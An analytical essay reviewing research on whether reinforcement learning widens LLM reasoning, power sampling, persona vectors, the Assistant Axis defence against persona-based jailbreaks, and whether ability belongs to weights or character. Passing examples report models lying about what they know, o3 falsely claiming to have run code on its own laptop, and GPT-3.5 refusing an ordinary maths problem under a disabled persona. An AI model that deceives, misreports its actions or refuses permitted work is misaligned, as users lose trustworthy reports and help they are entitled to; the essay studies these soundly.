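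Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. A trained version has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 54%. With a hundred attempts, the base model solves about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) at least once, and the trained model solves 60%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 46 attempts. Training has made the model 27 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it has also left the model unable to solve 40% of the problems.

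Yue and colleagues report this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The starting models in the programming and image tests had already received some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare true base models with trained ones.

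The table shows results from their more controlled experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They tested it on 821 problems kept out of training from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. GRPO, RLOO, Reinforce++ and DAPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
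| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

Training more than doubled the share of Omni-MATH problems the model solved in one attempt but did not clearly raise the share it solved in 256 attempts. This supports the view that training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

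The evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is more mixed. Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently overtake trained ones, but the models trained with RLOO and Reinforce++ did slightly better than the base model on both sets. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest loss came from longer training with GRPO. By step 450, the model could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems.

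Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. To see whether the trained model's solutions were new, they measured the probability the base model assigned to them. It was about as high as for the more likely of the base model's own responses, but this check covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

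The gap between 10.2% and 69.1% on Omni-MATH is large enough that a better prompt could help a lot. An expert persona that made the base model's rare correct solutions common could do part of what training does. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same ordinary prompts and did not test expert personas, so their results can't show how much of the gap a persona would close.

Distillation, another kind of post-training, did extend what the model could solve. It trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe therefore applies to reinforcement learning as they tested it, not to post-training in general.

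### Lucky guesses

High values of k also reward lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. A base model doesn't guess uniformly, but more attempts give it more chances to reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

In the earlier example, the base model had a 2% chance of answering each problem correctly on any one attempt. If only a quarter of its correct answers came from sound reasoning, that chance would drop to 0.5% when lucky guesses are excluded, and its pass@100 would fall from 87% to 39%. The trained model's pass@100 would still be 60%, assuming its reasoning was sound, so counting lucky guesses can change which model appears better.

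Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing by reading solutions to the problems that each model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model sometimes got right without showing any working. Among the remaining hard problems they could judge, the base model solved five of six with sound reasoning, and the trained model four of six. These checks make it unlikely that guessing alone explains the results, but the AIME samples are tiny.

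Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each solution several times.

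The base model caught up with the trained one by ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and another competition set, and it had none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems or had seen them in pretraining, and that Minerva's physics problems were too unlike the training problems.

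The judge counted a solution as correct only if its reasoning was complete as well as accurate. Presentation could therefore favor a trained model that spells out every step over a base model that skips obvious ones. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and report that the base model often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Presentation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but more human checks would show how much it contributes.

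They also offer a mathematical argument for why rewarding only final answers should improve the reasoning. Let p be the current share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. Each solution's advantage is its reward compared with the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. On average,

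advantage of sound reasoning = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

advantage of flawed reasoning = −p(α − β) / σ

If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, α is greater than β, so training makes sound reasoning more common. For example, with p = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, the average advantage is about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning.

This argument explains how training can improve reasoning without anyone grading the steps. But it doesn't show that training creates solutions the base model could never have produced, because it assumes the base model already produces some sound ones. It also applies only to the training problems, and Wen and colleagues say it can't guarantee improvement on others. The claim that training lets the model solve a wider range of problems therefore depends on the AIME results.

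Code offers better evidence, since a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover as in mathematics, while Wen and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others in which trained models stayed ahead on programming problems and pass@k improved for k up to 1,024. These studies used different models and training data, so the outcome may depend on the training.

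### Better answers without further training

Karan and Du tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning by changing only how they sampled from a model. Their method, power sampling, favours whole responses to which the model assigns high probability. It samples each response x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for x and α = 4 in most experiments.

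Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which favours probable tokens one at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. Opening A has a 40% chance and leads to one solution. Opening B has a 60% chance and leads to two solutions, each with a 30% chance overall. The solution that starts with A is therefore the most probable complete solution, but a temperature of 0.25 favours opening B and produces A's solution only 16% of the time. Power sampling with α = 4 produces it 61% of the time. Power sampling helps if the most probable complete solution is also the most likely to be right.

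The software can't list every possible response, so it approximates this distribution by repeatedly revising a draft. It writes a block of text, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, without using the correct answer. With Karan and Du's settings, this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

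The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one final answer. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and the GPQA set has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The last column is for models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
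| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
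| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 24.2 points. Without this training, lowering the temperature raised the score by 13.0 points and power sampling raised it by 20.8, so most of the improvement in single answers did not require new weights. When Karan and Du allowed several attempts, power sampling scored higher than the trained model because its answers were more varied.

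Karan and Du call Phi-3.5-mini a base model, but they used the instruction-tuned version, so its results show what better sampling can do for a model that has already had post-training. Lowering the temperature nearly tripled its score on HumanEval. Training the model on mathematics reduced its HumanEval score to 13.4%, so power sampling's 60-point lead over the trained model is partly due to damage from the training.

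The table may also contain an error. The two Qwen models have the same HumanEval and GPQA scores under ordinary sampling, although one specialises in mathematics and the other doesn't. They could have tied on both by chance, or someone may have copied one model's scores to the other by mistake. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, takes its figures for ordinary sampling from this table, so any error would carry over into its comparisons.

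Power sampling also uses far more computation per answer, so a fairer comparison would let the trained model use the same number of tokens, for example to vote over nine answers. Even so, the results make it hard to treat a base model's ordinary single-attempt score as a measure of its ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 reply, suggests how training might extend what a model can solve. It uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the base model's limit, then adds guidance from a teacher on those problems before further reinforcement learning. It reports gains at both one attempt and 256 attempts on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation, since the teacher supplies solutions that the model would rarely or never find by itself.

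In the open models these studies tested, much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from making correct solutions more frequent, but some training also seems to let models solve problems they couldn't solve before. The mathematics experiments mostly used models with up to 32 billion parameters, partly because such training is expensive, so the results may not hold when a large developer trains for much longer.

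The line between base models and post-trained models is also becoming less clear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* calls its model a base model even though its training includes a reasoning stage. It reports that this model and other recent base models can occasionally solve difficult problems without examples. If such a model rivals a chat model when given many attempts, its training may already include some of what used to be done in post-training.

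### Persona directions that survive post-training

Test scores can't show whether post-training preserves or replaces a model's characters. One way to find out is to look for the characters in the model's internal activity before and after post-training.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Because base models don't follow instructions reliably, the researchers described a character called Alex who had one of the traits, or its opposite, and let the model continue a story about what Alex would do.

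They built a persona vector for each trait much as Karvonen built his skill vector for chess. They compared the model's average activity over responses that showed the trait with that over responses that showed the opposite. They then added this vector to the model's activity while it answered neutral questions, and another model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait.

Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The vector for evil had nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

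The early vector for a trait could also make the fully post-trained model show that trait, even though the vectors had continued to change during pretraining. The earliest and final vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Post-training reduced some of the effects, especially when it taught the model to prefer harmless answers, but did not remove the directions. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

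This supports the persona selection model, in which post-training selects from characters learned in pretraining. But all four traits concern how a character behaves, not what it knows. A direction for humour can survive post-training even if no matching direction exists for expertise in law. If researchers did find an "expert" direction, they would still have to check whether adding it made answers more accurate or only made them sound more expert.

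### Holding a chat model near its default character

Marks and colleagues cite a similar direction, which tracks how close a model is to the Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found it in *The Assistant Axis* by having three chat models answer the same questions both as themselves and in 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and pirate. They subtracted the average activity across the roles from the average for the default Assistant and called the result the Assistant Axis.

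When Lu and colleagues added the axis to base models, sentences that began "My job is to" more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often spiritual purposes. These models had never learned to be an AI assistant, so the axis must have drawn on kinds of people they already represented.

Roles such as lawyer, economist and researcher are near the Assistant's end of the axis. Models given one of these roles typically accepted it but still identified themselves as AIs. For example, when Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named the lab that developed it. When Lu and colleagues pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

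This suggests that, given a bare expert prompt, the Assistant often plays an expert rather than being replaced by one. If so, it is less surprising that such prompts have little effect on exam scores. But the questions in this test were about identity, so the answers can't show whether the economist born in São Paulo knew more economics than the Assistant did.

Lu and colleagues then tried to keep models near the Assistant, using a method called activation capping. At selected layers, it changes the activity h as follows:

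h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies towards the Assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. When v has length 1 and τ is 5, the method adds 2 in the Assistant's direction to activity that measures 3, and leaves activity that measures 7 unchanged.

On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. It left scores about unchanged on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues tried many settings and chose among them partly by scores on these same tests, so the results may slightly understate any loss. The threshold may also need adjusting for other languages, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that thresholds set in English do not transfer.

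The unchanged scores show that models can do these tasks while staying near their default character. They don't show that personas have no effect on ability, because Lu and colleagues describe no expert persona in the benchmark tests. The models were presumably answering as the Assistant already, so holding them there would have changed little. The experiment didn't test whether moving to an expert character would help, or whether an expert near the Assistant's end of the axis would do better than the Assistant.

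The axis also doesn't capture every difference between answers. In ordinary chat responses, the main directions along which roles vary accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers, and it could well include an expert's knowledge. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same exam with and without an expert persona, and with and without capping. If the persona raised accuracy only without capping, its benefit would depend on the model moving away from the Assistant. If it raised accuracy equally with and without capping, the model could use the extra expertise while staying close to its default character.

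## Whether the ability belongs to the model or to the character

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a weak student, it failed most of the school mathematics problems that it otherwise solved. We can say that Claude could solve the problems all along and the persona hid this, or that Claude produced a student who really could not solve them. Both descriptions fit the scores, but the first treats ability as belonging to the model and the second treats it as belonging to the character.

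### Four answers

The simplest answer is that the ability belongs to the weights. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and treat everything else, including the sampling method and the prompt, as conditions of the test. This explains why findings carry over from one conversation to another. Thousands of conversations run on the same weights, so a skill that a prompt brings out in one should appear wherever someone uses that prompt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also ties capability to a given set of weights, θ. It counts a task q as within the model's reach only if the probability that the model solves it, P_θ(q), is above a threshold δ, which excludes lucky guesses.

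A defender of simulator theory might say instead that the ability belongs to the character. The nearest published view is Keeling and Street's (2026). *What's it like to be a chat?* argues that characters exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions. The paper is about minds, not test scores, so applying its view to abilities is a reconstruction. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the persisting character an illusion, because different copies of a model, in different data centres, may write successive replies. Keeling and Street answer that copies with the same weights would continue the conversation in the same way. More fundamentally, they think the character was never inside any copy, because the user and the model produce it together, much as two people playing Dungeons & Dragons create characters together. They consider the character real because nobody could predict the conversation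 efficiently without attributing mental states to it.

The same argument can be made for abilities. A trainee teacher practising on a simulated pupil can predict her next mistake from knowing that she can't carry digits, but not from the model's billions of weights. If such predictions keep coming true, the inability is a real feature of the pupil, whatever the weights contain. An example from Marks and colleagues supports this view, though they use it to discuss deception. In it, a model has two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to produce an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know the results even though the weights contain them.

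A more cautious answer is that the ability belongs to the weights under a stated prompt and format. This is also a reconstruction, but Harding and Sharadin come close to it. They accept "deployment-specific" abilities, meaning what a model can do in the setting where people will use it. They also hold that a model's boundary is largely a matter of convention, and that it makes sense to include anything that stays fixed in every evaluation. If a company's product always opens with the same hidden instructions, its testers could reasonably treat the weights and the instructions as one system.

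The philosopher David Chalmers offers some support for including the conversation as well. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent", a term that leaves open whether it has a genuine mind. He thinks the quasi-agent is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and persists although many machines run it. Extended to abilities, his view explains why a sister's birthday that the user mentioned can be recalled in one conversation but not in another with the same weights. It doesn't attribute the ability to a character, because one conversation may contain a doctor and later a pirate, and both could use the birthday.

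The last answer is that which thing has an ability depends on the purpose at hand. This answer can draw on Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a short note about when the word "belief" is appropriate. Shanahan finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because the model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. The word fits better as the system gains conversation, vision, tools and perhaps a body. Words for abilities may work similarly. We might say that the weights encode contract law, that a chatbot can explain it, and that an agent with an email account can serve notice on the seller. People already talk this way about hospitals. They say that both a hospital and its surgeon can perform transplants, even though the hospital loses that ability if the surgeon resigns, while the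 surgeon keeps it.

### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin develop their account with the example of Kevin, who claims that he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single answer wouldn't settle whether he can, because he may be right by luck or wrong because the light is poor. Even a long run of correct answers could mislead, because he might have memorised those vases, or sorted them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happened to be the most worn.

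They think most researchers use a simpler idea, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. This definition accounts for luck and poor light, but not for coincidence. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

To exclude such cases, they borrow an old idea from the philosophy of action, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Slightly simplified, their definition is:

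A model can do a task if and only if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds across questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at the task.

They call this "trying" for convenience, without claiming that a model has a will. One test for it is to vary the input. If a model is adding, its answer to "what is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that always outputs 57 fails this test because its answer doesn't change when the number does. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail and measures how often the rest are correct. The evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs.

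This works well for base models, which often do something other than the task. When GPT-3 answered a request for a translation with blanks and underscores, it was presumably continuing a worksheet. Those outputs say little about its French. If outputs that are not attempts never succeed, then

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose a base model attempts a translation half the time and gets 60% of its attempts right, for a score of 30%. A prompt that makes it always attempt the translation doubles the score to 60%. A prompt that leaves the attempt rate at 50% but raises the success rate of those attempts to 80% brings the score to 40%. Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples mainly get a model to try, while a request for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it does. A persona might do either. The "masterful French translator" persona may have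 made the model attempt the task more often, and the mathematics teacher persona seems to have raised scores partly by making ChatGPT write out its working. Neither effect requires the model to be playing a different character.

The weak student is a harder case. In the problem about ages, the student answered 44 when the father was 45. If the evaluator holds the persona fixed, the answer would presumably change with the ages but stay the same when the problem is reworded, so it would count as a failed attempt at the sum. If the evaluator instead treats the persona as an irrelevant detail and varies it, the answer changes to 45 when the student is strong, so the 44 would not count as an attempt. But a strict application of this test would also discard the correct answer, because it changes when the student is weak.

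One explanation for both outputs is that the model writes what the described student would write. If the ability belongs to the model's weights, the model solves the sum when the role calls for it and avoids the solution when it doesn't. If the ability belongs to the character, the strong student tries and succeeds, while the weak student tries and fails. The outputs fit both descriptions. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not be enough to determine what an output is directed at, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

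Their definition also has trouble with a model that never tries. If safety training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible fix, which is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a model that produces text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to write the words that carry it out.

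With this repair, ability becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to choose the threshold δ. Qwen2.5-7B could solve many olympiad-level problems, but only in a small share of its attempts. If δ is 50%, a problem it solves in 2% of attempts is beyond its ability under ordinary sampling. Harding and Sharadin would count the sampling method as a condition the evaluator may change, so better sampling could bring that problem within the model's ability. But if a person has to pick the correct solution out of hundreds, part of the credit belongs to that person.

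### General, specific and masked abilities

A general ability isn't tied to a particular occasion, while a specific ability is what a person can do here and now. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Jian may be able to hit a home run but not be able to hit one on the next pitch. Similarly, someone who has left his bat at home still has the general ability to bat, even though he can't bat at that moment.

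A general ability can be present but masked. Most adults can break a vase, but not while it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. Adding or removing the wrap doesn't change their strength or skill. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about a product with a content filter that perfectly blocks a certain kind of output. The model inside can still produce that output, even though the product can't.

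Many of the losses that personas cause look like masking. GPT-3.5 refused to solve a mathematics problem as a physically disabled person but solved it as an able-bodied one. A homework website with the disabled persona in its hidden instructions would have lacked the specific ability to solve that problem, even though the model's weights retained the general ability. After successful machine unlearning, by contrast, no prompt should bring the knowledge back. Nobody can try every prompt, so the claim that an ability is gone always rests on a limited search.

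Post-training changes the weights, which makes it harder to tell whether an ability belongs to the model or to the character. Harding and Sharadin regard the result as a new model, but they think that training on human preferences usually leaves most underlying abilities in place and changes what the model attempts. They point out that such training makes relatively few updates, that common methods penalise large departures from the original model, and that a little further training undoes the effect. Their argument supports masking where post-training teaches a model to refuse, but it may apply less to training that rewards new solutions, such as long reinforcement learning on mathematics.

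An expert persona can help by bringing out hidden skill only when the model has skill it isn't already showing. Random opening moves seem to have hidden some of the skill of Karvonen's chess models, and pushing the models towards strong play recovered about half of the lost performance. A chat model that already answers as a competent assistant may have little hidden skill for a persona to bring out.

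### An actor and an author

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an actor or an author, and the two comparisons have different implications for ability. An actor playing a surgeon has to hold a scalpel convincingly and pronounce the names of drugs, but she doesn't have to be able to remove an appendix. An author writing a brilliant detective has to put the deductions on the page, where readers can check them. He needn't be as quick as the detective, because he can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, or spend a month on an inference that the detective makes in a second.

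A model playing an expert must itself have any ability that the performance actually demonstrates. When it plays a contract lawyer, it supplies the professional tone as an actor would. It supplies the answer to whether a seller may withdraw her offer more as an author would, because that answer is in the text and is either right or wrong. If a model writes a valid proof while playing a mathematician, the proof is as valid as a real mathematician's.

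Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, notes that when a model with access to tools plays an assistant who shops and sends messages, "Real emails are sent, real items are purchased." He limits this point to carrying out tasks, and thinks an assistant that professes a desire for self-preservation is only playing a role. By the same reasoning, a lawyer persona can give real legal answers even though it never had a career in law.

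Comparing the model to an author fails in one important respect, because an author can revise, while a model that answers directly writes one token after another and can't go back to plant a clue. Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare a dialogue agent to a performer in improvised theatre, who has no script and starts without a settled character. An improviser playing a detective has to work out the deduction on the spot. Reasoning models are more like authors, because they can draft and check before they answer.

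Playing someone less able takes a different skill. A comedian who plays the piano badly for laughs usually has to know where the right notes are. When OpenAI's o1 played a weak student, it adopted the manner but still gave the right answers, so its 99% score in that role reflects both its mathematical ability and its failure to imitate a weak student's mistakes.

Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that researchers use the vocabulary of role-play in many, potentially contradictory ways to describe language models. They focus on deception, but the same ambiguity affects claims about ability. "The model role-played an expert" can mean that it sounded like one or that it did an expert's work.

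### Judging the four answers

The table shows what each answer implies about personas.

| The ability belongs to | Can a persona add one? | Can it remove one? | Does it survive a change of persona? | How much may the prompt supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, it can only bring one out | No, it can only mask one | Yes | Anything short of doing the task |
| The character | It can bring in a character who has it | It can bring in one who lacks it | Not necessarily | Whatever the character could know |
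| The weights under stated conditions | Yes | Yes | Only a new test can tell | Anything, if the report states it |
| Different bearers | Depends on the bearer | Depends on the bearer | Depends on the bearer | Depends on the purpose |

The view that the ability belongs to the model's weights fits the experiments, in which personas often caused large losses but rarely produced large gains in models that were already answering well. It also explains why the right answer returns when the persona is removed. But its claim that a persona can't add an ability is true by definition, since any success with the persona shows that the weights already had the ability. No experiment could contradict the claim unless it specified in advance which prompts count and how reliable the success must be.

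Saying that an ability belongs to the character is riskier than saying it belongs to the model, because a character has a stable inability only if it keeps failing when the questions change. Prompted characters often fail on some questions and succeed on others. GPT-4o's fictional characters often knew about events from later in their own stories, and even models trained on historical characters' answers often retracted the characters' false beliefs when challenged. A more intensive kind of training made those beliefs hold up better, so abilities may belong to the character when training has built that character into the weights. We still need the weights to explain why no character can report a fact that the model never learned.

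Tying ability to stated conditions is the safest choice because it claims nothing beyond what someone measured. But it predicts very little, and users want to know how a model will do with prompts that nobody has tested yet. Moving one role to a different place in the prompt changed Gemma3-12b's score on the same algebra questions by as much as 35 points. This view treats each placement as a different system with a different ability. It is more natural to say that one model had some ability in algebra and that the format interfered with the score.

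People speak of an ability as belonging sometimes to the model and sometimes to the character. Allowing both uses lets a developer and a customer ask different questions about the same product, but it is only useful if they say which one they mean before they see the score. Otherwise a developer could credit the model when a persona does well and blame the character when it does badly.

Attributing the ability to the weights is the most useful of the four answers for claims about what a model can do, provided that the answer comes with limits on the search and on the prompt. The stated conditions matter more for claims about what a user will get from a particular product. Attributing the ability to the character adds something only where the character's limits persist across prompts and follow-up questions.

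### How much a prompt may supply

Some prompts contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin exclude this case because a model that repeats what the user told it isn't trying to do the task. Prompts that provide more than a bare persona but less than the answer are harder to judge. A textbook chapter, for example, helps with many questions without answering any of them outright. A model that succeeds with the chapter in its prompt can answer questions by consulting the text, which is useful but differs from knowing the subject.

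A practical check is to keep the prompt fixed and change the question. A prompt that says to output 57 stops working when the numbers change, but one that contains a chapter on addition still works. Prompts written separately for each question, such as the expert descriptions that Gemma 2 wrote for Luz de Araujo and colleagues, can't pass this check. A correct answer may then be partly due to the model that wrote the prompt.

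Using the answer key to choose a persona for each question supplies information about the answer, even when the persona itself contains none. A choice among the 162 personas that Zheng and colleagues tested can carry up to log₂ 162, or about 7.3 bits, which is in principle more than enough to identify the correct answer among four options, since that takes only 2 bits.

The user may also contribute skill. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Someone who knows the format of chess records can get good moves from a model that plays badly when a beginner asks for a move in plain words. The weights are equally capable in both cases, but the beginner doesn't know how to draw out the skill.

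### Whether heavily trained models are still simulators

Shanahan and colleagues described base models, and their theory may no longer apply after long post-training, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers regardless of which character seems to give them. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random initial weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Those networks had no training text, so their skill can't have come from a character in it. With enough reinforcement learning, some of a language model's mathematical skill might not come from a character either.

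Some evidence also suggests that post-trained models do more than predict text. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On heads, it would calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and on tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability, as a good predictor of coin flips should. The post-trained model was completing the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own replies.

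Marks and colleagues don't think this refutes simulator theory. One possible explanation is leakage, in which post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in every character, including the user. They also expect training to reuse the characters a model already has, because that is easier than building a new agent from scratch. In one comparison they cite, fewer than 1% of the internal features researchers identified were specific to the post-trained model. They warn, though, that reused features may be easier to find and interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Human traits also persist. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

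An intermediate possibility is that post-training teaches a model a simple mechanism for choosing which character to produce, which could raise its scores without improving any character. Marks and colleagues have the intuition that their theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think the theory could become much less useful.

Most of this evidence concerns personality and preferences. A model's Assistant might have a human-like manner while the model solves equations by methods that no character in its pretraining text used. A more useful question about ability is whether a model's score on a given task depends on the character. When the models played the weak student, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score changed and o1's did not. Simulator theory helps describe Claude in that test but adds little for o1. If more models behave like o1, the view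 that abilities belong to the character will explain fewer of them. The view that they belong to the weights is unaffected either way, because it doesn't require a character.

### What a test report must state

A report should specify the exact weights, whether they belong to a base model or a post-trained one, and whether anyone trained them further for the test. It should reproduce the whole input, including the persona and its position, any hidden instructions and worked examples, and the chat format. It should also include the sampling method, the length limit, any tools and the number of attempts. If there was more than one attempt, it should identify who or what chose the final answer.

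The report should give separate counts for wrong answers, refusals, outputs that did not attempt the task, and responses that the scoring program could not read. A count of unreadable responses could have shown whether Gemma3-12b scored near chance on AQuA mainly because it was bad at algebra or because the program could not read its answers.

Readers also need to know who chose the prompt and whether they used the test questions to choose it. A report can attribute a gain to the persona only if it compares the persona prompt with no persona, an irrelevant persona of similar length, and a neutral prompt that gives the same hints and makes the same request to show working.

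A claim should go no further than the test supports. "With this prompt, the system scored 84%" needs only the details above and a margin of error. "This model can do the task" needs reliable success on new questions, with a prompt that doesn't do the task for it. "This model can't do the task" needs a serious search through other prompts, formats and sampling methods, because the ones used in the test might have masked the ability. "This character can't do the task" needs the character to keep failing when the wording changes and someone presses it for the right answer.
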